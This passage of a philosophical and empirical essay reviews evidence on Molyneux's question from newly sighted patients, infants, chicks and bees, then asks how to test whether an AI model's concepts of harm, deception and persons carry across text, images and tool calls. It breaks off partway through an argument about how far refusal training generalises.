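In 2009, Held set out three requirements for a fair test, which Schwenkler quotes. The patient must have been continuously blind since birth. After surgery, they must see well enough to tell the test objects apart. Testing should begin as soon as possible, ideally when the bandages come off, before the patient can learn what objects they know by touch look like.

The last two are hard to satisfy together. Sight is at its worst just after surgery. Ben-Ami, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Form Perception as a Bridge to Real-World Functional Proficiency*, explain that stitches can temporarily distort the eyeball and that patients take drugs that keep their pupils wide open. Sight usually keeps getting sharper for about six months. But a patient who waits six months will have spent that time picking up cups, climbing stairs and looking at their own hands.

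Within minutes of gaining sight, a person may begin to use touch to learn to see. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Integration of Tactile and Visual Information by a Newly Sighted Child*, filmed a Tibetan girl from the moment she first saw after cataract surgery. Within 24 minutes she could reach for things accurately and grasp them. About 32 hours after she first saw, she recognized by sight an object she had held while looking at it. On the third day she recognized by sight an object she had only felt.

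Unlike Held's patients, the girl could not match objects from sight to sight, or even from touch to touch, until that same third day, so there was no period in which she could match within each sense but not between them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two senses are arranged in advance so that they can calibrate to each other immediately. That may be so, but she had been using touch all her life, and her failure to match by touch on the second day suggests that she had trouble with the task itself, perhaps with remembering the object or understanding what the researchers wanted. By the third day she had also had plenty of chances to look at things while holding them, and we can't tell from one child which of these explanations is right.

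Held and colleagues asked whether patients could learn to match sight and touch if they used both senses but never saw and felt the same things together. If patients still improved, they would have needed time to learn to see, not time to learn how the two senses correspond. For several days, though, someone who had just gained sight would have to be kept from touching anything they looked at, which would be hard to ask of a child.

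### Combining sight with touch

In *Development of multisensory integration following prolonged early-onset visual deprivation*, Senna, Andres and colleagues (2021) used judgments of size to study whether people who gain sight late ever come to combine sight and touch as sighted people do. To combine a seen size with a felt one, a person has to know which sizes correspond.

In the first experiment, 16 patients felt an object 2 centimeters high while looking at it through a lens that made it appear 1.75 times as tall, and then chose the matching size from ten objects. Someone who trusted only touch would choose about 2 centimeters, and someone who trusted only sight about 3.5. The patients gave sight an average weight of 0.34, which would put their choice at roughly 2.5 centimeters. Sighted people gave sight more weight, even when they saw a blurred image. Seven patients took the test within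 about a month of surgery and again about four months later, when their weighting was indistinguishable from that of sighted people.

The second experiment measured whether using both senses made the patients more precise. If the errors of sight and touch are independent, the best way of combining them is to give more weight to the more reliable sense, which reduces the typical error to

$$\sigma_{VH} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_V^2\,\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_H^2}}$$

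where $\sigma_V$ is the typical error by sight and $\sigma_H$ the typical error by touch. If someone is usually out by 4 millimeters by sight and 3 by touch, they could get down to 2.4 by using both. As a group, the 23 patients in this experiment did no better with both senses than with touch alone. However, some of them were only days past surgery. Five patients came back for more tests. Two days after surgery they fell short of the best possible precision, and at four months and a year Senna and colleagues could no longer detect a shortfall. With five people a moderate shortfall would be easy to miss, and the results for the whole group were too varied to show how fast patients learn.

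Ben-Ami and colleagues gave 23 Prakash patients a puzzle with ten wooden blocks to fit into slots of the same shapes. The patients took 148 seconds on average before surgery and 84 seconds within a week of the operation on their first eye, although their eyesight was hardly any sharper. Sighted children wearing goggles that blurred their vision went from 31 seconds to 24 when they repeated the puzzle, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ben-Ami and colleagues therefore think that practice alone is unlikely to explain the patients' gain. Practice could still explain some of it, because the patients started out much slower and had more room to improve. The puzzle also allows children to look at a block while holding it and to feel for the slot. The result shows that the patients could soon use their new sight, but it gives little evidence about whether they could recognize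 by eye a shape they knew only by touch.

The two senses can also come to work together without deliberate effort. If two objects weigh the same but one is smaller, the smaller one feels heavier to most people. *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired in individuals with a history of congenital visual deprivation* found that people born with cataracts had this illusion when tested a year or more after surgery.

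### What remains different

Patients can improve quickly at matching and judging size without gaining normal sight. Doctors regard early surgery as urgent. *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients* notes that each extra week of blindness in the first three or four months of life lowers the sharpness of sight a child will eventually reach. M.M., who went blind at three, was still at chance at matching solid shapes seen from different angles more than a decade after his operation. Naveh, Attias and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-level understanding of social scenes requires early visual experience*, found that children who gained sight late were worse at understanding what people in a scene were doing together and at reading body language.

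Some links between sight and other abilities also take far longer than Held's five days. *Recalibrating vision-for-action requires years after sight restoration from congenital cataracts* reports that 20 patients needed years before they could match sighted people in readjusting their movements to what they saw. *Audiovisual spatial recalibration but not integration is shaped by early sensory experience* found that patients combined sight and hearing normally when judging where something was, but their hearing did not adjust in the usual way after repeated mismatches with sight. Training may help with some of these problems. *Multisensory training improves the development of spatial cognition after sight restoration from congenital cataracts* (Senna, Piller and colleagues, 2024) reports that patients' sense of space improved quickly with training that paired their movements with lights and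 sounds.

*A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability* (Badde, Sourav and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that some patients have a link between the senses but do not always use it. The researchers gave people a brief vibration on each hand and asked which side came first. Sighted people make more mistakes with their arms crossed, because they automatically place a touch in the space around them, where the right hand is now on the left. People who have been blind since birth do not. The study tested 19 people who were born with cataracts and had surgery at ages from 2 months to 21 years. When the task involved only vibrations, crossing their arms made no difference, as in people blind since birth. When the researchers mixed in trials with sounds, which the patients had to locate in the space around them, the same patients' judgments of touch became much worse with crossed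 arms, as sighted people's did.

The patients could therefore place touch in outside space, but did so only when something in the situation prompted them. The comparison is imperfect because only seven of the 19 took part in both experiments, and those seven always did the version with vibrations alone first. It is still a reason to be cautious about treating failure on a single task as proof that a link is missing. This caution applies less directly to Held's patients, because the researchers explicitly asked them to compare what they felt with what they saw.

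### Why the patients failed at first

At first, Held's patients had little or no ability to recognize by sight shapes they had felt, but at least some of them could match shapes fairly well within a week. They may have failed initially because they lacked a link between sight and touch, as Molyneux proposed, or because they did not yet see shapes well enough to compare them with anything.

*Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch* argues that years of blindness may have changed the patients in ways that make them unrepresentative of other people. Brain recordings from people who had late cataract surgery show a fairly normal first response to a pattern, followed by a much weaker response from areas that process it further. The patients' sense of touch may also differ, since sighted people recognize a square or a triangle by touch more quickly when it is in its usual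 orientation, while people blind from birth are equally fast in any orientation. The patients might therefore lack a connection between sight and touch that develops normally in people who see from birth. Their failure to match shapes would then show only that the connection does not survive, or does not form, without early sight.

The speed of the improvement counts against the more drastic versions of this idea. At least one patient made up much of the deficit in the five days after the first test, without any teaching. Brain areas that had failed to develop over 8 or 17 years would be unlikely to recover so quickly, and patients with far more experience of seeing still struggle to see solid shapes. A missing link between sight and touch that is easy to learn fits this timing better, especially if patients only need to learn what a few features such as corners and curves look like. But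 a patient who had worked out a good strategy for the test by the second attempt would have improved just as quickly. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need patients who can recognize a shape by eye from several angles, cannot yet match it to what they feel, and have had no chance to reason their way to the answer. Held's experiment did not establish that any of its five patients could recognize a shape by eye from several angles.

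## Evidence from infants, animals and sensory substitution

Long blindness can damage the visual part of the brain, so a patient's failure to recognize shapes after gaining sight through surgery is hard to interpret. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher suggested asking instead about an imaginary patient without this damage, who would be much like an infant. A patient's success would be hard to interpret too. Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) point out in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* that someone who gains sight late may have learned what things look like from other people's descriptions.

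Newborns and newly hatched animals are useful subjects because they have seen little or nothing, nobody has described anything to them, and their eyes and brains are ready for sight. In an essay published in 1795, the economist Adam Smith described the behavior of chicks, foals, calves and human babies, which he thought showed that Berkeley was wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill later accepted the point about animals but denied that it applied to people. The main drawback of these subjects is that a baby or a chick can't say which object is the cube, so researchers have to infer the answer from what it looks at or walks toward.

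### The pacifier experiment

In 1979 Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton gave 32 babies, all about a month old, a pacifier to suck for 90 seconds without seeing it. Half got a smooth ball and half got one with eight small nubs. The babies then saw large orange versions of both balls side by side. *Old and new versions of the Molyneux question* (Spence and Di Stefano, 2024) reports that they spent 71.8% of their looking time on the ball that matched the one they had sucked, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A second group of 32 babies spent 67.1% on the match.

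The result was very influential, but Maurer, Stager and Mondloch (1999), in *Cross-Modal Transfer of Shape is Difficult to Demonstrate in One-Month-Olds*, found two weaknesses in the design. It had no comparison group of babies who had sucked nothing, so some of the looking might reflect a general preference for one ball. Each baby also took the test only once, so the matching ball appeared on only one side. Many babies of this age look mostly to one side regardless of what is there. With 16 babies to a group, the matching ball could easily end up on the favored side for most of them.

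Maurer and colleagues added a comparison group and gave every baby a second look with the balls' positions swapped. Half of the 48 babies looked to the same side more than 80% of the time on both looks, and what they had sucked made no difference overall. On the first look alone, babies who had sucked the smooth ball looked mostly at the nubby one. But 10 of these babies consistently favored one side, and for 8 of them the nubby ball was on that side. The effect did not recur in 16 new babies.

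The researchers then repeated the original procedure, adding only the second look. On the first look, 18 of 32 babies looked longer at the matching ball, compared with 24 of 32 in Meltzoff and Borton's first experiment. Babies in the repeat spent an average of 54.9% of their looking time on the match. Because babies vary so much, this result is consistent with a true preference anywhere from about 40 to 70%, so it doesn't refute the original on its own. But two other teams had already failed to find a clear effect in the 1980s. When Maurer and colleagues excluded babies with strong side preferences from all their groups, the rest looked at the match only 52.7% of the time on the first look. If there is an effect, it is probably much smaller than the first reports suggested.

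*Learning and Intermodal Transfer of Information in Newborns* (1994) reported that babies 12 hours old could match information across senses. The babies controlled how long a picture stayed on by sucking. Maurer and colleagues object that the experiment measured sucking rather than looking, and that babies often suck less when they are looking hard.

### From hand to eye in newborns

In 2003 Arlette Streri and Edouard Gentaz tested touch by hand, rather than by mouth, in 24 newborns with an average age of 62 hours. Twelve held either a cylinder or a prism, about a centimeter across, without seeing it, while the other twelve held nothing. All the babies then saw larger versions of both shapes. Those who had held a shape looked longer at the shape they hadn't held, while the others looked equally at both.

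The method relies on habituation, the loss of interest in something repeated. Streri, de Hevia and colleagues (2013), in *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?*, explain that a newborn repeatedly given the same object holds it for less and less time, then holds a new one for longer. After losing interest in a shape by touch, the babies in the 2003 experiment also seem to have been less interested in seeing it. Streri and colleagues conclude that babies can recognize by sight a shape they have held, even before they have had a chance to learn how its look goes with its feel.

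This is better evidence than the pacifier experiment, because the comparison group rules out a simple preference for one shape and neither shape has nubs to count. But a prism has edges along its sides and a cylinder doesn't, so the babies may have carried over that single feature rather than the whole shape. The groups were also very small.

Later experiments by Streri's group found that newborns could transfer shape from touch to sight but not from sight to touch, although they could match rough and smooth textures in both directions. If newborns had a single concept of a cylinder that sight and touch could both use equally, the transfer should work both ways. But newborns are clumsy at exploring things with their hands, so they may have failed because they never felt the shape properly.

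Streri and colleagues report that the transfer from touch to sight disappears at five months and returns at six. They attribute this to babies learning to reach for what they see. Spence and Di Stefano treat the inconsistent results in older babies as a reason to doubt the newborn result. In one set of experiments from 1981, six-month-olds matched touch to sight only when they could keep feeling the object while they looked. The ability could disappear and return as babies develop, but a series of small studies of a weak effect would produce much the same pattern.

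### What looking time can show

Meltzoff and Borton's babies looked longer at the familiar shape and Streri's looked longer at the new one, yet both teams counted the result as recognition. Either preference can indicate recognition, because babies tend to look at a familiar thing while they are still taking it in and turn to something new once they have had enough of it. But if researchers do not predict the direction beforehand, they can mistake a chance preference in either direction for a positive result.

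If two groups of babies differ only in whether they have felt an object, and they then differ in what they look at, touch must have influenced their looking. What they noticed is less clear. Spence and Di Stefano suggest that the pacifier babies, if they matched anything, may have matched hardness, texture or the number of nubs. They also note that a newborn may treat a sight and a feeling alike without recognizing any similarity between them, because it may not yet distinguish the two senses. Someone who has the concept of a cube can also draw conclusions from calling something a cube, and looking time gives no evidence of that ability.

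Versace and colleagues add that even very young babies have had some experience of seeing and touching. Researchers cannot ethically keep a baby in the dark to prevent this.

### Chicks reared in the dark

Chicks hatch with well-developed senses, can walk within hours, and come to no harm from a day in darkness. Versace and colleagues hatched them in the dark in boxes containing either smooth wooden cubes or wooden cubes with twelve metal bolts sticking out of the sides. After at least 24 hours, they put each chick in a lit arena, where it saw for the first time. A smooth cube and a bolted one turned slowly in two corners, behind a mesh that kept the chick from touching them.

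The test relies on imprinting, the tendency of young birds to become attached to whatever they are first exposed to and to approach it later. Of 103 chicks, 72 went near at least one of the cubes within six minutes. Chicks that had lived with smooth cubes spent 61% of their time near either cube beside the smooth one, compared with 45% for chicks that had lived with bolted cubes. The groups already differed in the first minute. The researchers had also put a box with twelve visible bolts behind the smooth cube, so the chicks could not simply have gone toward the corner with more metal.

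The evidence is the difference between the groups, because the chicks from the bolted cubes spent 55% of their time near the bolted one, which is too close to 50% to mean much alone. We cannot tell from the experiment which individual chicks recognized anything. Both objects were cubes, so the chicks could have succeeded by linking how protrusions feel to how they look, which requires much less than telling a cube from a globe. But they had never seen anything before, so they cannot have learned this link by seeing and touching the same object.

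Chicks also seem to link sounds with shapes. Speakers of various languages match the made-up word "bouba" to a round shape and "kiki" to a spiky one. Loconsole, Benavides-Varela and Regolin (2026), in *Matching sounds to shapes*, tested 40 chicks within a day of hatching. The chicks first got used to shapes that had both round and spiky edges, then saw a round shape and a spiky one while a speaker played one of the words for the first time. Of the chicks that heard "bouba", 80% chose the round shape first, compared with 25% of those that heard "kiki". Loconsole and colleagues suggest that such links may reflect the physical world, since round objects tend to make lower, smoother sounds when they roll or hit something.

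Spence and Di Stefano report that people blind from birth do not show the bouba-kiki effect, and that patients who gain sight develop it only gradually.

### Bees, apes and earlier experience

*Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses* (Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka, 2020) reports an experiment with cubes and spheres, the shapes in Molyneux's question. Some bumblebees learned to tell the shapes apart by touch in the dark, and others learned by sight in the light, with the objects out of reach. Each group could then tell them apart using only the other sense. Solvi and colleagues conclude that bees have internal representations of shape that do not belong to either sense. In Queen Mary University of London's *Bumblebees can experience an object using one sense and later recognise it*, Solvi warns that this doesn't mean bees experience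 the world as people do.

Of these animals, only the dark-reared chicks had no earlier experience of seeing and touching things together. The bees had done so all their lives, as had the apes and monkeys that matched felt shapes to seen ones in experiments around 1970. The apes also needed a great deal of training. The bees, apes and monkeys show that a brain, even one as small as a bee's, can transfer information about shape from one sense to another, but they may have learned to do this.

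Bees transfer learned patterns between some senses but not others. *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns* found that bees that had learned a pattern of scents, such as a circle or a cross, then preferred the same pattern when they saw it. *Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees* found no transfer in either direction between patterns of warmth and visual patterns, although bees could learn both. A bee's senses therefore probably do not all feed one general map of shapes. If AI models are similar, a concept that carries over from text to images need not carry over to tool calls.

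### Sensory substitution

A sensory substitution device gives people information through one sense that they would normally get through another. Some devices turn a camera's picture into vibrations on the skin, and others turn it into sound. They can help blind people read or get around. A user who learns to recognize a square from vibrations is identifying a familiar shape through a new channel, which is close to what Molyneux asked about.

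Users of sensory substitution devices need practice before they can tell objects apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some people take this delay as support for answering no, because the new patterns mean nothing to users until experience connects them with known shapes. Others think the devices reveal connections between the senses that already existed, because users need so little practice.

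The same learning time can support both answers because both predict some delay. People who have a single concept of a square for all their senses must still learn how the device works, for example that a buzz on the left of the back stands for something on the left of the picture. People with no inborn link between the senses may still learn a simple code quickly. Training users on a few shapes and then testing them on new ones would be more informative. They could recognize a triangle the first time only if they had learned where each buzz belongs, rather than memorizing pairs of shapes and buzzes.

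A third view is that these devices extend a sense instead of replacing one. A person who feels vibrations on the back is still using touch, so the test only approximates Molyneux's experiment. Evans proposed avoiding this problem by directly stimulating a blind person's visual cortex to produce flashes of light arranged in a square or a circle. Researchers have since tried this kind of stimulation, but the results have not settled the question.

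### Why newborns and patients might differ

If the newborn and chick results are right, some links between the senses exist before experience of both senses, yet Held's patients could barely match touch to sight two days after surgery. Spence and Di Stefano doubt there is much to explain, because they find little convincing evidence that human babies match shapes across the senses from birth. They think people learn such links gradually, from what usually goes together in the world. The results from dark-reared chicks are harder to explain this way, but Mill's objection still applies, since a human baby is far less developed at birth than a chick.

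The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. Averaged across the two groups, the chicks spent 58% of their time near the matching cube, and Held's patients chose the matching object 58% of the time. The figures are not strictly comparable, because time spent near an object is not the same as a correct answer. But one result is interpreted as a yes and the other as a no partly because Versace and colleagues had 72 chicks and Held had five patients, and a weak tendency is much easier to detect in a larger group.

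If Streri's newborns really did recognize the shapes, poor eyesight cannot fully explain the patients' initial failure, because newborns also see blurrily and struggle to keep their eyes on things. Long blindness is a more likely cause. The chicks spent about a day in the dark, while the patients were blind for 8 to 17 years, long enough for the damage that Gallagher wanted to exclude, though their rapid improvement suggests that any damage was not severe. Age could matter even without blindness. If sighted babies lose the transfer at five months and rebuild it by reaching for what they see, a blind child may lose the early link at the same age and be unable to rebuild it until after surgery.

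The shapes may account for part of the difference. Evans imagined a deaf person who has learned to tell steady from pulsing vibrations on the skin and then gains hearing. He thought few people would doubt that this person could tell a steady tone from a pulsing one. Spence and Di Stefano point out that this might not require an inborn link between the senses, because the likeness could simply be obvious. The difference between a smooth cube and a bumpy one may be similarly easy to match across the senses, whereas Held's patients had to compare complicated forms made of building blocks. Testing newly sighted patients with these cubes would show how much of their difficulty came from the shapes.

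## What would make a model's concept the same in text, images and actions

Researchers had to judge patients, babies and chicks mainly by what they picked, looked at or approached. With a model, researchers can also examine and change its activations, so they can test for more than a correct match. They can test whether a concept refers to the same things in text, images and actions, presents them in the same way, and leads to the same conclusions. They can also test whether the same internal state carries the concept in all three, and whether changing that state changes what the model does in each.

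People who pass one of these tests usually pass the others. For example, someone who recognizes a crossbow in a photograph also knows that it can kill. The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggests that models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, so passing one test is weak evidence that a model will pass the others.

### Same reference

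A concept refers to whatever it correctly applies to. Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers and place orders. The model's concept of a crossbow refers to the same things in text, images and actions if it picks out crossbows, and only crossbows, in descriptions, photographs and orders. The reference differs if the model sorts descriptions correctly but counts ordinary hunting bows as crossbows in photographs.

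A few sorting mistakes do not settle whether a model has a concept, because someone can have a concept and misapply it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of a brain state in a frog that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. If the state stood for whatever caused it, it would stand for "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Many theories therefore hold that a state stands for what evolution or learning selected it to detect. By that standard, a model that learned to pick out crossbows in photographs is mistaken about the hunting bow. If its training never involved sorting photographs of weapons, it is harder to say whether it misapplied the concept of a crossbow or correctly applied a broader one.

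### Same mode of presentation

Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly and that Clark Kent can't, although they are the same man. The German philosopher Gottlob Frege explained such cases by saying that two names can refer to one thing but present it in different ways. Lois's two concepts therefore count as the same under a test of reference, but not under a test that compares how they present him.

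*Mental Filing Systems* (Henry Clarke, 2022) describes a sign that someone is thinking of a thing in one way rather than two: they can combine what they know about it without first learning that it is the same thing. Lucy knows that Honey is a dog and hears that Honey hates going out in the rain, so she can conclude that at least one dog hates the rain. If she knew the dog only as H, she would first have to learn that H was Honey. Plans work the same way. Pierre, in Paris, wants to go to Londres and sees a train for London, but he doesn't decide to take it until a stranger tells him that Londres is London.

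The shop could give its model a written rule against selling crossbows, then show it a photograph of a crossbow and ask it to order another like it. The model passes if it applies the rule directly. It fails if it can name the object but applies the rule only after being told, or writing out, that the photograph shows a crossbow. A model that writes out its reasoning may often include this step and follow the rule, but it is then in Pierre's position and may break the rule whenever it leaves the step out.

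### Same inferential role

*Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) describes the view that a representation's meaning is its role in perception, thought and decision-making. On this view, a model has the same concept of a crossbow in text and images if it draws the same conclusions from the word and the picture, for example that a crossbow is a weapon and a bad present for a six-year-old. It doesn't have the same concept in both if it warns against the present when a customer writes the word but recommends it when the customer sends a photograph, even if it can name the object in the photograph.

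Neither a model nor a person could pass this test if it were applied strictly, because a photograph supports conclusions about color and size that the word does not. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from an early age, could mean the same as anyone else by "Water tastes great", though none of her thoughts had the usual connections with sight and sound. Block replies that a theory of meaning can include what words refer to as well as the inferences they support, so Keller and other people mean the same thing because they are talking about the same stuff. He also suggests counting only some inferences, or accepting close similarity instead of identity. Researchers can do both when they test a model, by choosing the conclusions that matter most to how it should behave.

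*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a way to test inference by changing the model's internal state. The researchers showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, pictures of national flags, altered the parts of its activations related to the country, and asked for either the country or its capital. If they change France to Japan and the model answers "Tokyo" when asked for the capital, the model is also using the concept it got from the picture to infer other facts. Their control over the answers depended on which directions in the activations they altered and how, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept in this way.

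### Same internal state and same effect on behavior

Philosophers call the internal state that carries a concept its vehicle, which in a model may be a direction or a set of units. A model's concept of harm passes the vehicle test if the same direction separates harmful from harmless cases in text, pictures and tool calls. It passes the test of causal use if changing the vehicle changes the model's behavior in every modality and not only in text, for example by making it comply with harmful requests of all three kinds. Researchers can check this by altering activations where the model is processing the image, where it is processing text, or both, as *Through the LENS* (2026) does.

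Millière and Buckner point out that the change in behavior also has to make sense given what the concept is about. A general malfunction would not count, even if it affected every modality.

A model's internal representation of a concept can be clear but have little effect on its output. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examined how language models separate numbers by how many digits they have. The categories were clearest in layers 16 to 27, but altering them there shifted the model's confidence in its judgments by only 0.01 to 0.06. In layers 5 and 8, where the categories were still forming, the shift reached 0.621.

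*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that systems often perform a task about equally well even when their representations are not very similar. To perform equally well, they need to share only the information relevant to the task, whereas similar representations must also agree about everything else.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, compared vehicle and use within one model. Gemma 4 can reach 52 by adding 17 and 35 or by subtracting 39 from 91, and it can receive either problem as text or as an image. For each combination of format and operation, the researchers looked for 22 directions, in a space of 3,840 dimensions, along which they could swap one answer for another. If $h_b$ is the activation for a problem whose answer is 52, and $h_d$ the activation for one whose answer is 71, the swap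 is

$$h_b' = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_d - R^\top h_b)$$

where $R$ contains the 22 directions and $R^\top h$ gives an activation's position along them. The rest of the activation stays as it was. If the directions are the right ones, the model now answers 71.

The researchers then used the directions they had found in one format in the other, keeping the operation the same. This recovered 53.2% of the effect, where 0% is no better than random directions and 100% is as good as the format's own directions. When they also rotated and rescaled the changes, recovery rose to 91.4%. In a toy example where the activations are just two numbers, going from 52 to 71 might move them by (2, 0) in text and by (0, 1.3) in an image. The image change is the text change rotated by 90 degrees and shrunk to 65% of its length, roughly the shrinkage that Juan and colleagues measured.

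A number from text and the same number from an image have much the same structure and the same effect on the answer, but their vehicles only partly overlap. Many similarity scores can miss this because they do not change when one set of representations is rotated. Transfer was also stronger from images to text than the reverse. Across all cross-format pairs, directions from images recovered 57.7% of the effect in text, while directions from text recovered only 33.4% of the effect in images. The images showed only typed sums on a white background, so the vehicles might overlap less if the model had to count 52 apples in a photograph.

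An effect on behavior may also be delayed. Within the 22 directions, Juan and colleagues isolated a 13-dimensional part that had almost no effect on the digit the model was about to write. When they used this part to swap a number for another with the same first digit, such as 52 for 57, the model kept the first digit but changed the second to match the new number in 77.6% of cases. Researchers who checked only the first digit would have wrongly concluded that this part had no use. They could make the same mistake with tool calls, where the field that makes a call harmful may come many tokens after the change.

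Philosophers disagree about whether two vehicles can belong to one concept. Nicholas Shea thinks they can if both connect to the same lasting body of information, according to *Concepts at the Interface*, Machery's (2026) review of Shea's book of that name. Machery objects that thinking about cats can also lead someone to think about poetry, and it's unclear why poetry is not then part of the information about cats. This problem is at least as bad for a model, where almost any state can influence almost any later one. Causal use is more helpful for predicting what a model will do, because researchers can specify in advance which effects they are looking for.

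### Ruling out failures of perception

A model may fail these tests with pictures because it didn't perceive what was in them. Held and colleagues also tested whether their patients could match touch to touch and sight to sight, and the same design works for models. In the text-to-text condition, the model reads about someone poisoning a drink, then chooses which of two other descriptions describes the same kind of act in different words. The image-to-image condition does the same with photographs. In the text-to-image condition, the model reads the description and chooses a photograph.

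Suppose the model scores 96% from text to text, 91% from image to image and 60% from text to image, where guessing would give 50%. It understands the task and can tell the photographs apart, so the low score probably reflects a weak link between text and images. If it instead scored only 62% from image to image, it would have trouble with the photographs, and its 60% from text to image would be little evidence of whether it has one concept or two.

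Schwenkler's objection to Held's sight-to-sight condition applies here too, since a model could match two photographs of poisonings just because both show a dark bar. The correct photograph should therefore have a different setting and colors from the original, and the wrong one should look more like it.

A model could also connect text to a photograph by describing the photograph in words and comparing the two descriptions, much as Molyneux's man could count corners. Asking for an immediate answer makes this less likely, though the model could still do something similar internally. Juan and colleagues turned off their model's written reasoning. They also used only sums it answered correctly in both formats, so a failure to read the images cannot explain their results.

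The equivalent control for actions is to ask the model whether two tool calls would have the same effect. For example, one call might delete a company's backups, and another might set their retention period to zero days. If the model can't tell that these calls have the same effect, it probably doesn't understand the tools, so its failure to match either call to a written description of the damage would reveal little about its concept of harm.

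These controls do not show how the model came to link text and images, and it may have learned about the same thing separately in each. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) addresses this with an experiment that removed a concept from one stream of training data and kept it in another. The experiment compared the resulting model with one trained on the concept in both streams and one trained on it in neither. The streams trained the model to answer questions about images and to generate them, but the same comparison would work for text and images or for text and tool calls.

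### Harm

Some harm is visible, such as one man stabbing another, and a model could sort many pictures of it correctly by looking for blood and weapons. But it would also class surgery as harmful, and it would miss harm that depends on context. For example, a photograph of a house with an open window and a question about when a family goes on vacation are each harmless alone, but together they may be part of a plan for a burglary. With tool calls, the harm may be only in the consequences. For example, changing a setting to zero is harmful if the setting is the number of days a hospital keeps its backups.

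A model that relied on blood and weapons to recognize harm would fail the test of reference, because its concept of harm would pick out different things in pictures and in tool calls. To detect this, researchers have to include all these sorts of harm in their tests. They should also check that people can classify the pictures correctly. A photograph of a man helping an elderly woman at a cash machine could show kindness or theft, and a model that can't tell which may still have the concept of harm.

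Recognizing that a picture shows harm is also different from recognizing that an answer would contribute to harm. For example, writing a caption for an archivist's photograph of a bombing hurts nobody. So even if a model has a single concept of harm, researchers could find one direction by comparing violent pictures with peaceful ones and a different direction by comparing harmful typed requests with harmless ones.

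### Deception

Deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something false, so it requires an audience and a belief, and a picture by itself has neither. A photograph of a dented car accurately records the dent, but it becomes deceptive when someone attaches it to an insurance claim for a different car. Similarly, the same tool call to change a file's date may correct an error or mislead an auditor.

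This makes it hard to run the image-to-image condition. Without the setting, the model lacks the information it needs, but if the setting is given as text, the model may detect the deception from the words alone. One solution is to keep the words fixed and change the picture. For example, the claim could always be for a red car with a particular license plate, while the photograph shows either that car or a neighbor's. The model then has to use the picture to tell an honest claim from a false one.

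The inferential test is probably the most informative one for actions. A model with one concept of deception should predict that the new date will mislead the auditor, just as a false sentence misleads a reader, and that the auditor and the reader would both object if they found out. A model that has only learned to avoid writing false sentences may not flag the call as wrong, because every word in it could be true.

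### Persons

It is at least clear what a concept of a particular person should refer to. Suppose a model has read that Maria is hiding from her ex-husband. Three requests could each put her in danger: one user types her name and asks for her address, another uploads her photograph and asks where she was standing, and a third asks the model to look up the address of customer 40213, who is Maria.

If the model has no information linking customer 40213 to Maria, it lacks a fact, not a concept. The test is fair if the model has already seen a record that connects the number with her name. The model passes if it then uses what it read about Maria when given only the number, without being reminded of the connection. If it needs the reminder, it resembles Pierre, who wanted to go to Londres and ignored the train to London. The photograph is a fair test only if the model has learned to connect Maria's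 face with her name.

A model also needs a general concept of a person as someone who can be hurt. A command that raises the interest rate on 4,000 accounts affects thousands of people, but it contains no names or faces. The model may treat named people with care but fail to infer that rows in a database can represent people who will struggle to pay.

### Whether language can hold an abstract concept together

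Cermeño-Aínsa argues that Molyneux's question makes sense for shape because people can both see and feel it. Nobody would expect someone who gained sight to recognize by eye a rose they had only smelled. A seen cube and a felt cube have the same corners and edges, and in Evans's view they also occupy the same places around the body. A burned hand and a stolen pension may share no perceptible property. Even if the senses share an inborn representation of space, which Berkeley denied, that would not explain how someone recognizes both the burn and the theft as harm.

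Language might provide the connection instead. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (2026) that words give people abstractions few could invent for themselves. People who lack number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live among people who count. Named categories are also easier to learn. On this account, a child could come to group burns with thefts partly because adults call both harm. Millière and Buckner describe a related argument by Piantadosi and Hill that a concept such as justice gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text.

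Some evidence suggests that what a model learns from text can help it with images. *If you can describe it, they can see it* (2024) reports teaching pretrained models new visual concepts using only written descriptions. The models had already learned something about how things look, so a description could combine familiar features. This should work better for an unfamiliar animal than for harm, which has no typical appearance to describe.

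The case against comes partly from brain research. Lupyan and colleagues report that Evelina Fedorenko's group found a brain network that responds to language but not to tasks about numbers, actions or other people's thoughts. The group concluded that language is for communication and that thought does not depend on it. Adults who lose language after a stroke also show no pronounced loss in their ability to understand what others believe, an ability that deception requires.

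Lupyan and colleagues reply that people may need language to develop this ability even if they can later use it without language. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language struggle to understand other people's beliefs. The same distinction between developing an ability and using it applies to models. A model could learn what deception is from text and then recognize it in a picture or a tool call without putting it into words. Or it could learn the concept from text and never connect it with either.

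Researchers have had limited success activating abstract concepts inside models. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) derived directions from photographs illustrating 20 abstract concepts, then steered models along them. Even at the most effective layer, steering made Qwen2.5-VL-7B name the intended concept only 24.4% of the time. The model may lack a single direction for each concept, or the directions may have represented something more concrete that the photographs had in common.

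## Why the reach of value training depends on shared concepts

Suppose developers train a model to refuse to help people build bombs, and all their training examples are typed conversations. The argument that this training could also cover photographs and tool calls has four steps:

1. Training ties refusal to an internal state that is active when the model reads the training examples.
2. A photograph of someone building a bomb, or a request to order the parts through a tool, produces the same state.
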